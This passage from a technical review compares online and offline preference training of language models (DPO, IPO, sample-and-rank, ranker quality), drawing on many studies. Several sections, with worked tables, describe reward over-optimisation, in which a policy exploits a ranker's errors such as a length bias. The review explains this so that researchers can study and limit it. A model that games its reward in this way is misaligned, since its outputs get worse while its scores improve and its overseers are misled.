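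IPO's theory does not guarantee that the optimal policy will improve on the policy that supplied the pairs. The optimal policy maximises its win rate against that source, minus β times its KL divergence from the SFT model. A copy of the source would win 50% of the time, but with β at 0.1 and a KL divergence of 5, the penalty would reduce its score to zero. The untouched SFT model has no penalty, so it would score higher if it ever won. Even perfect optimisation might therefore not have matched the strong policy, depending on how far that policy had moved from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues expect the optimal policy to improve on the source, so they see a conflict with theory here and suggest that the theory fails because it assumes the data include every possible response.

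*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about quality. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a large reward model had sorted from best to worst. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen response raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected. Improving the chosen response also added seven to nine points when the quality gap within each pair was kept about the same.

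The two results may be compatible. The UltraFeedback pairs contain responses of clearly different quality, while Tang and colleagues' pairs came from a single policy, so the two responses in each pair may have been similar in quality. The policy was also about ten times larger. A further test used the model's own samples as rejected responses in 10% of the data. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Good chosen responses and some on-policy data seem to work best together.

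### Better classifiers, another loss and larger models

DPO and IPO train the policy as a classifier of pairs, but Tang and colleagues found that policies that classified more accurately did not tend to write better responses. On the fixed pairs, online policies classified slightly worse than chance, yet they wrote better responses than offline policies that classified 60 to 70% correctly. Among the offline runs too, accuracy had little relation to the win rate. The offline policies were less accurate on their training pairs than the rankers, at most 70% compared with about 70 to 90%, but this does not seem to explain why they wrote worse responses.

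This is understandable because an online policy learns to distinguish between the responses it currently writes. Those responses change as it learns, so it never has to become good at classifying any fixed set. But no policy could classify pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the theoretically optimal policy would classify such pairs almost perfectly, so all the policies were still far from optimal.

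They then replaced IPO with Best-of-2, a loss that only raises the likelihood of the better of two responses. The online advantage remained on two of the three datasets, while on Chat Arena the offline run did as well or slightly better. But with this loss, the shuffled replay closely matched online training over the range of KL divergences that the runs reached, so having the right responses was nearly enough, and their order hardly mattered.

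Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not close it. On summaries and helpfulness, shuffled replay came much closer to online training as the policy grew, while the original fixed pairs caught up more slowly. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much order matters. The ranker stayed at 770 million parameters in these runs, and a larger one would probably have improved the online results further.

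The last experiment compared fixed datasets that differed in the source of the two responses. "Early" and "late" refer to online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps.

| First response | Second response | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, close to the SFT model | Original data, close to the SFT model | Among the best |
| SFT model | Early online policy | Among the best |
| Early online policy | Late online policy | Worse |
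| Late online policy | Late online policy | Little better than the SFT model |

Pairs worked best when at least one response came from the SFT model or a similar model. A large difference between the responses was not enough, since the early and late policies also differed considerably. For someone who can sample only once, this supports sampling from the SFT model, as SLiC-HF did, over borrowing pairs from a much better model. RSO is also consistent with this finding, because it selects good responses from the SFT model's own samples.

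### Where the best responses lie

Tajwar and colleagues studied when on-policy sampling is worth the effort. They began with a bandit problem, in which the learner makes one choice and receives a reward for it. The prompt was one token, the response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward was an average over the response's tokens. The reward was known exactly, so ranking errors could not affect the result.

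In the first version, the reference model rarely produced the tokens with the highest reward, while in the second it already produced them often. With the total number of samples fixed, the policy learned faster from frequent small batches than from infrequent large ones. Stale samples did much more harm in the first version, where the policy had to change more.

The next experiments used small language models with rewards based on response length. The policy was trained against a reward model learned from preference pairs, but the true reward was still easy to measure.

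| Task | Best responses | Does the reference model already write them? | Do the preference pairs resemble its output? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Close to the average length | Yes | Yes | All methods about equal |
| Min Length | As short as possible | Rarely | Yes | On-policy DPO best |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Rarely | No, 95% were cut short | On-policy DPO best, and stale samples cost more |

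The columns correspond to two conditions. One is whether the reward peaks where the reference model already puts its probability. If it does, training on fixed data works well, and even plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses may be enough. If it doesn't, on-policy sampling helps, because each batch moves the policy a little closer to the peak and the next batch is sampled from the updated policy.

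The other condition is whether the preference data overlap with the reference model's output. In Skew Length they overlapped little, but the data contained many of the short responses that earned the most reward. Direct DPO used these responses much better than plain fine-tuning did, and on-policy DPO did better still. Tajwar and colleagues did not test the remaining case, where the reference model already writes the best responses but the preference data overlap little with its output.

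Length is an unusually easy preference to learn. A reward model trained only on long responses can still learn that shorter is better and apply that rule to lengths it wasn't trained on. Human judgements about helpfulness or accuracy are harder to extrapolate, so Skew Length probably makes on-policy sampling look safer than it would be with a real ranker scoring responses far from its training data.

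Tajwar and colleagues expect most real tasks to resemble Min Length in that the reward peaks away from the reference model's typical output, because people tend to prefer longer answers than it usually writes. They checked this with AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a separate reward model in place of human judges. Fresher samples gave higher rewards with both methods they tried, though they compared newer and older samples from the policy rather than samples from the policy and other models.

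Sampling has a limit when the best responses are very far from what the model usually writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online preference training remains constrained by what the model produces. If good responses never appear among the candidates, the ranker cannot choose them. Fixed data from a stronger model can contain them, though the policy may then have trouble learning to write them.

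### What pushing responses down adds

Tajwar and colleagues say a training objective has a negative gradient if it includes a term that lowers a response's likelihood. DPO and IPO have one because they lower the likelihood of the rejected response, and reinforcement learning has one because it lowers the likelihood of samples with below-average rewards. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses has no negative gradient.

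The effect was large whenever the policy had to change a lot. In the bandit problem, IPO on fixed data did better than fine-tuning on the best of several samples, and adding a penalty on the worse samples to the fine-tuning loss closed the gap. DPO also improved on the reference model much more than plain fine-tuning did, both on AlpacaFarm and for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. In Mode Length, the two methods were about equal. SLiC-HF had shown the same benefit on Reddit summaries.

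Likelihood displacement also appeared in all of Tang and colleagues' IPO runs. The chosen responses in the fixed dataset became less likely, and their likelihood fell fastest in offline training. This can be harmless for an online policy, which may now be producing better responses than the dataset contains. For an offline policy, any improvement has to come from whatever other responses become more likely.

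Tajwar and colleagues saw displacement with DPO only in some cases. With Pythia on AlpacaFarm, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, but with Mistral on UltraFeedback, the chosen ones became more likely and only the rejected ones became less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to pairs whose responses differed more, such as one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. In the bandit problem, the chosen responses became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many, perhaps because the model could no longer adjust each response separately.

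On-policy sampling and the negative gradient each helped, and combining them helped most. On-policy DPO learned faster than both offline DPO and PPO in Min Length and Skew Length. One likely reason is that on-policy sampling can correct the squeezing effect described earlier, which moves probability to responses that are already likely under the policy, good or bad. Offline training never scores these responses, whereas an online policy soon samples them, so the ranker scores them and the next update can make the bad ones less likely.

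This would also explain why shuffling hurt IPO but not Best-of-2. A loss that never pushes down the probability of a response has no squeezing effect, so it depends less on training on the policy's latest responses. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects with one idea from statistics. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and here the peaks of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ are the responses it gives most often. One can measure the difference between the policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ in two directions:

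$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The forward version is large if the policy rarely gives a response that $\pi^*$ often gives. Minimising it is "mode-covering", because the policy has to spread over all the peaks. The reverse version is large if the policy gives responses that $\pi^*$ almost never gives. The policy can keep it small by covering only one peak, so minimising it is "mode-seeking".

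The usual explanation, as in *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), is that the two lead to different results when the model is too limited to match its target. Tajwar and colleagues show that they also differ early in training, even when the model could match the target exactly. They derive the update for a single gradient step in a model that can adjust each response separately. Up to a constant that is the same for every response, the log-probability changes by

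$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(\pi^* - \pi) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,\pi\,\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big]$$

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that responses A and B are equally good and C is poor. With η at 1, one step gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Optimal policy | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| After one forward step | 42% | 17% | 40% |
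| After one reverse step | 57% | 15% | 29% |

The reverse step moves more probability away from the poor response, mostly to A, which the policy already favoured over B. After enough steps, both versions would reach the optimal policy. But developers usually stop training early to avoid over-optimisation, so a method that quickly makes poor responses unlikely has an advantage.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that on-policy reinforcement learning minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, which is mode-seeking, and that offline fine-tuning on chosen or highly rewarded responses minimises a forward one. They also class offline DPO and IPO as mode-seeking, but they prove only that, for any model, there is some dataset on which training with a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as much as training without one. This does not show that a given human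 dataset has this property, or that the policy will settle on a good response, and in direct calibration it may settle on a bad one.

Mode-seeking also reduces variety. In the example, A and B were equally good, but the reverse step made A almost four times as likely as B. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the tendency of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to concentrate on a single solution to the reverse KL divergence. A mode-covering objective may perform worse, however. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL as penalties that keep the policy close to the one that generated its samples. The forward penalty made training steadier but gave worse final results. Because the penalty measures distance from the sampling policy, not from $\pi^*$, this result supports Tajwar and colleagues' account only by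 analogy.

### Later experiments with larger models

Experiments in 2025 with models of around 8 billion parameters again mostly found an advantage for online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful measure of what renewing the responses during training adds, because its offline data came from the starting model. Its offline DPO was therefore one round of sample-and-rank. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on users' requests, where a reward model picked the best and worst responses. They trained it separately on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers.

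| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | MATH-500, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| DPO on one round of samples | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO with new samples at every step | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |

On users' requests, one round achieved about half of the online gain according to GPT-4 and a quarter according to GPT-4o. In mathematics, it achieved just over half. Part of the difference on users' requests may come from repetition, because training used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes, and the offline policy saw the same responses each time. Repetition is a less likely explanation in mathematics, where there were about 260,000 problems. New samples every ten steps did almost as well as new samples at every step, which fits the tolerance for slight shuffling that Tang and colleagues found.

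Offline training did better than online training in *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages. Offline DPO on the model's own samples improved on the baseline by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. *CroCo* suggests that the online policy learned to exploit an external reward model. That may explain this result, but an external reward model doesn't always prevent online gains, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and found a large gain. *CroCo* also cites a proof in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that online DPO reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen responses. That proof assumes that the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy, so it doesn't cover online DPO in which both come from the current policy.

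The type of task can also reverse the result. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy data helped a Llama model more than off-policy data in mathematics and coding, but less in creative writing and personal recommendations.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, question whether new samples are necessary. They used the same prompts and reward model for both kinds of data, so the fixed pairs differed from the online ones mainly in which models had written them. Online training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. They then changed the offline method by replacing the reference model at regular intervals with a recent copy of the policy, and by clipping each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, training on the fixed data matched online training.

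They explain this with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, and argue that the changes make training data match what people think a model is likely to say. They took the shape of the curve from experiments with money and did not measure these perceptions. A simpler possible explanation is that pairs stay influential when the reference model keeps following the policy. In DPO, a pair loses influence once the policy's gap between the preferred and rejected responses exceeds the reference model's, and updating the reference model repeatedly brings the difference between those gaps back to nearly zero.

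The online runs in *Humanline* also updated the reference model, so some of their original advantage may have come from those updates and not from new samples. That cannot explain Tang and colleagues' result, because they kept the SFT model as the reference in both online and offline training. Updating the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, and *Humanline* does not compare policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Tang and colleagues did.

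The repair worked only with text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. In the least likely quarter of the data, the average probability per token ranged from 0.36 to 0.70, and training on that quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

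## Why can a model gain from its own samples when no human has judged them?

The ranker in sample-and-rank usually learns from the same human comparisons that direct calibration trains on, so its labels can't contain any human judgement that the comparisons lacked. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) frames the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about their source but never add any. Training a ranker may lose some of what people expressed, and sampling from the model adds nothing about what people want, so direct calibration should do at least as well as sample-and-rank.

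They also prove that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. A policy's log-probabilities define a reward, as in DPO. If the ranker can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy, and training finds the best fit each time, then optimising a policy against the ranker produces the same policy as direct training. This holds however many pairs there are and whatever responses they cover, so a shortage of data doesn't by itself favour either route.

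The explanation they find most convincing is that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one.

### Why judging may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every square.

A language model has a similar problem because it writes one token at a time, and the right probability for an early token depends on everything that might follow. In the optimal policy, the reference probability of a token $y_t$ is multiplied by $e^{q(y_t)/\beta}$ and rescaled, where

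$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{endings} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\big]$$

and $r$ is the reward of the completed response. Suppose that β is 1 and a response can open in two ways. After opening A, the reference model writes a good ending (reward 2) 10% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. After opening B, it always writes an ending with reward 1. The value of A is 0.49 and that of B is 1, so the optimal policy shifts towards B, even though the best response starts with A. If the reference model finished A well half the time, A's value would be 1.43 and the shift would go the other way. A ranker needs to learn only the three rewards. A policy must also learn how the reference model tends to finish each opening.

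A ranker and a policy of the same design could still represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the ranker learns a fairly simple rule for judging. Optimising against that rule limits the search to policies that score best under some simple rule, whereas direct calibration has to search all policies.

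Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for two-token responses when the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the ranker's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$. DPO's token values mix the reward with the reference model's probabilities, so they involve nearly every feature. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, and DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The ranker's rate assumes an estimator that is impractical to compute at scale, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee. In their experiments on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implied reward when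 data were scarce.

### Testing the explanation on summaries

Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on the Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They used DPO for both routes, so only the training pairs differed. The ranker started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one extra layer to output a score, and learned from the same comparisons. For each post, they sampled 25 summaries, used the ranker to order them, and paired the top one with the bottom one. They call this online DPO, but each round drew its samples from a frozen model, which makes it sample-and-rank.

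With GPT-4o as the judge, sample-and-rank from the SFT model beat direct calibration by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human data. A round of sampling from the directly calibrated policy also improved that policy more than a second pass over the human pairs with the same number of training steps.

The number of pairs does not explain the gain, since adding prompts nearly tripled the sampled pairs but barely changed the win rate. The ranker and the policy came from the same model and data, but the ranker matched held-out human comparisons more accurately than the policy's log-probabilities did. It was also better at picking the best of many samples. A ranker much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of equal size, which Swamy and colleagues take as evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

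One result supports the hypothesis less clearly. When pairs of the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, replaced the human comparisons, sample-and-rank from the SFT model did no better than direct training on those pairs. If a simple ranker were the whole explanation, it should have helped here too. It did help in the next round, when the samples came from the improved policy. This probably means that the source of the responses accounts for much of the first-round gain, and that the ranker mainly helps by labelling responses the original data didn't contain.

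The hypothesis implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little planning for the policy to learn. A round of sampling from the directly calibrated policy added about one point at most. In the second, the reward was a summary's overlap with the poster's own, measured by the standard ROUGE-L score. To judge by this rule, a ranker would have to memorise the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Sampling brought no improvement, but another pass over the fixed pairs brought a little, so the policy still had room to improve.

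Both results fit, but each also has a more mundane explanation. In the first test, twenty-five two-word summaries may include few that are new and better. In the second, a ranker without access to the reference summary will predict overlap with it poorly, so the result may show only that a bad ranker doesn't help.

### Wording, and the limits of each model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute a closely related explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses in order to rank them. They compare this kind of model, which DPO creates from a policy's log-probabilities, with an explicit reward model, which has a layer for scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found the implicit kind consistently worse in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and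 the disputed explanation was one reason proposed for that gap.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to score correct responses above incorrect ones without becoming likely to generate them. To score correct responses δ points higher, the policy need not raise their total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If correct responses started with a total probability of one in a trillion, they would still almost never appear after that increase. The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, a policy trained with DPO's loss distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but it failed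 to generate a single correct route.

They blame sensitivity to wording instead. When several small models were trained to prefer four phrases of agreement to four of disagreement, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. On UltraFeedback, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models again usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses. They had no such advantage when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

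This conflicts with Swamy and colleagues less than it seems. Razin and colleagues explain why a policy is bad at judging responses, while the question for direct calibration is why it is bad at writing them. In the Hamiltonian test, the policy learned its pairs almost perfectly but did not learn to write a correct answer, an extreme form of the same failure. Sample-and-rank could not have helped either, because none of the candidates would have been a correct route. The finding about wording also suggests why a separate ranker is useful on ordinary tasks, where many of a model's samples make the same points as the human data in different words.

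A ranker is only an advantage if it can represent what people want. Shi and colleagues work out which route wins with unlimited data when the ranker, the policy or both are too limited:

| | Ranker can represent the true reward | Ranker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the optimal policy** | Equal | Direct training at least as good |
| **Policy model cannot** | Ranker at least as good | Either may win |

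The ranker route in this table uses reinforcement learning. Sample-and-rank can instead train on fresh pairs with DPO, but DPO's loss still fits preferences rather than maximising reward. This version may therefore get only part of the benefit in the lower-left case, where the policy is the limited one.

### Over-optimisation

Sample-and-rank removes much of the mismatch between the policy and its training responses, but the ranker then has to compare responses unlike those it was trained on. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's performance on its training responses and its performance on the optimised policy's responses.

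The danger is over-optimisation, in which the ranker's score keeps rising while true quality falls. For example, a prompt might have three responses. The ranker correctly scores the first two at 2 and 1. The third is an odd response absent from the human data. Its true reward is 0, but the ranker scores it 3. The reference model assigns the three responses probabilities of 30%, 69% and 1%, respectively. The table shows how the optimal policy for the ranker's scores changes as the KL penalty weakens.

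| β | Probability of the odd response | Average score from the ranker | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 2.62 | 0.71 |

At first the policy improves by both measures, because most of the ranker's scores are right. Then it moves to the one response that the ranker gets badly wrong.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the effect easier to study in 2022 by using a large "gold" reward model instead of people. Tang and colleagues later adopted this design.

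One round of sample-and-rank runs less risk of learning the ranker's errors than PPO does, because the ranker only sees samples from the SFT model, and a response with 1% probability will often not be among them. Choosing the extremes of many samples increases the risk. If the ranker's errors vary as much between samples as true quality does, and both follow bell curves, then on average half of the top sample's apparent lead is error. Repeated rounds also increase the risk, since each new policy will write more of whatever the ranker overrated in the last round. The coefficient β in RSO is one way to limit how much selection relies on the ranker.

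Length is a common source of such errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model may learn length as a predictor of preference, and Stiennon and colleagues found a bias of this kind in tests on shortened summaries. Sample-and-rank can make it worse. If people choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, direct calibration trains on labels with that 60% split. A ranker that has learned the tendency and always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen will pick the longer one every time. Always choosing the higher-scoring response also removes random disagreement between labellers, which is probably part of why ranked pairs work well when the ranker is right.

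### How rankers perform on a policy's own outputs

A ranker doesn't have to get worse as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose reward is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, for tasks that have answer keys. During reinforcement learning of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers checked the reward against the key on all 25,600 answers in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. But the runs were short, and correctness is more clear-cut than human preference. The reward also had little effect in 57% of the groups of eight answers, because the answers in those groups were all correct or all wrong.

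Creative writing is a harder test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to label fresh pairs of stories throughout online DPO. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, labelled the data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately.

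At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the answer-only judges did, but they usually trained worse policies. The gold judge rated the best policy from an answer-only judge above the best from a reasoning judge in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with one reasoning judge saved at several stages of training, the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the version with 82.3%.

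Over-optimisation also occurred. With a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy that had used an untrained version of the same judge was at 542. Larger policies peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end.

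These results don't establish that judges should not reason. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge was itself an answer-only model, so it may share errors with the answer-only judges. A different model chose the answer-only policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting where the answer-only judge came out ahead, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line, and the gold judge's ratings evidently did not reflect this repetition, which anyone reading several of the stories would notice. The safer conclusion is that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to which judge will train the better policy, at least when the judges are all fairly accurate.

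Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for conventional reward models in *RewardBench 2*. On most of their benchmark, a ranker must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also tested 113 rankers on a task close to the selection step in sample-and-rank, picking the best of 16 responses from a fixed 8-billion-parameter SFT model, Tulu 3. The rankers' performance on this task correlated strongly (0.87) with their benchmark scores.

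The correlation was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the rankers for PPO, starting each run from the same SFT model. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version of it trained with DPO on the rankers' preference data averaged 60.3. Once a ranker was moderately good, a better one made little difference. Well-matched rankers with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version, and the best policy did slightly better.

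A poor match between ranker and policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the ranker had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even when that ranker had a higher benchmark score. Both families come from the same pretrained Llama model, but this did not prevent the drop. Results also fell when the ranker had been trained on prompts other than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring ranker's training recipe to one's own model and data instead of downloading the ranker.

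General-purpose AI models can also rank responses without preference training. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 76.5, while the best specialised reward model scored 84.1 with only 8 billion parameters.

It is less clear how large the ranker should be. Swamy and colleagues found no benefit from a ranker larger than the policy when choosing among summaries, but Raychev and colleagues found a considerable benefit. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, an answer-only judge of 14 billion parameters led to a peak rating of 1,719, compared with 1,488 for a judge the same size as the policy. The two findings may differ because of the task, or because Raychev and colleagues trained for much longer, which gives the policy more time to find a small judge's mistakes.

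### Retraining the ranker without new labels

If the ranker's errors come from a shift in the responses, one remedy is to retrain it as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* does so with the original labels. Its argument is that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will settle for the best fit on the SFT model's responses, and even unlimited data of that kind won't give the best fit for a later policy. The method therefore applies the correction that *WPO* leaves out, dividing the current policy's probability of writing each pair by the SFT model's:

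$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

PPO runs for 100,000 samples, the ranker retrains with the new weights, and PPO resumes with the latest policy as the reference model.

On the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model preferred the policy's output to the reference 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the corrected version. Most of this gain may not come from the weights. Such weights vary enormously between whole responses, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which means a pair that has become a million times likelier counts at most 1.4% more. In a single-seed test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the updated reference model won 67.5%, and the corrected version won 68.6% with two stages and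 71.7% with three. Updating the reference model also accounted for part of the improvement in *Humanline*.

In the same work, an older method that retrains the ranker on its own labels of the policy's samples did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons. This is unsurprising, since such labels can reinforce the ranker's mistakes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) had more success by continually adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses during PPO. The policy learned faster and got a higher true reward on a separate test.

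In the same experiments, DPO on the labelled pairs, which came from the SFT model, beat PPO or a close relative of it in three of six combinations of model and task. When the researchers varied the number of labelled pairs, DPO beat the ranker-based methods with fewer pairs and lost to them with more. This is the reverse of what Shi and colleagues' theory would suggest, and Swamy and colleagues saw no such change. PPO optimises against a ranker far more heavily than one round of sampling does, so a ranker trained on few pairs may be good enough for sample-and-rank but too weak for PPO.

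### Fresh human labels

Having people judge the model's own samples would remove both the policy's mismatch and the ranker's. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the way to overcome a fixed dataset's limited coverage, with the reward model and the policy improving together as new labels arrive.

Few studies measure what a policy gains from training directly on fresh human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues saw a benefit on summaries, but they used the comparisons to train a reward model rather than the policy directly, as did Stiennon and colleagues. In the closest test, Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o as the labeller and found that training directly on labelled samples from the SFT model did as well as sample-and-rank. Fresh labels may therefore make a ranker unnecessary for the first round.

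Having people label every sample would take too much time. Tang and colleagues' online runs used about 128,000 pairs each. At one minute per comparison, labeling the pairs from one run would take people more than 2,100 hours, and training would have to wait for each batch. It would be faster to have people label a small share of the samples, retrain the ranker on those labels, and let it label the rest.

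### How good the ranker must be

If labels are right with probability $a$ and the errors are random, the number of pairs needed for a given precision is proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$. As a rough example, suppose human labels match the typical reader's preference 80% of the time, and a ranker's labels on the model's own samples do so 65% of the time. The ranker then needs four times as many pairs, which are easy to produce. With thirteen times as many pairs, as in SLiC-HF, the ranker would need to be right only about 58% of the time to match the precision of the human labels. This ignores any benefit from training on the model's own responses, which should lower the required accuracy further.

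But a ranker's errors are systematic. If it overrates long answers or a particular opening line, training on more pairs will only strengthen that preference in the policy. A ranker with 65% accuracy and scattered errors could be more useful than one with 75% accuracy that consistently rewards the same fault. Average accuracy is therefore only a first check, and the pairs on which the ranker is most confident are also worth inspecting.

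The relevant accuracy is on pairs of the model's own responses to the training prompts. Accuracy on the original human comparisons will usually overstate it, as it probably did in SLiC-HF. About 300 new human comparisons would be enough to estimate the relevant accuracy to within five or six percentage points, and labelling them would take perhaps five hours. If there is more than one round of sampling, the check needs to be repeated on the latest policy's responses.

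## When do other models' responses work as well or better?

A weak model's best samples may be worse than answers that stronger models have already given to the same prompts. In experiments from 2025, researchers found that in such cases other models' response pairs can work better than the model's own, at least in the first round of preference training.

### Two sources, one judge

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) compared the two sources using the same prompts and the same judge. The off-policy pairs came from the usual version of UltraFeedback, which pairs the response GPT-4 rated highest out of four with one of the other three at random. For the on-policy pairs, the model in training wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a ranker with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets, replacing GPT-4's labels on the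 UltraFeedback pairs. After one round of DPO on either source, a second round again used either source, with the updated model writing new responses for the on-policy pairs.

Meta had already tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the three starting models, on human preferences. The other two, Zephyr-7B (a version of Mistral) and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, had received only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

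| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference pairs | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Other models | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own samples | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Other models, then own samples | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own samples, then other models | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

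Llama-3 always gained more from its own samples, but Zephyr initially gained more from other models' responses. In the first round, it gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback's response pairs, which came from other models, and 5.6 from its own samples. After the UltraFeedback round, training on its own samples added another 12.5 points, while more training on UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Two rounds on its own samples left Zephyr at 19.2%, below its score after one round on UltraFeedback.

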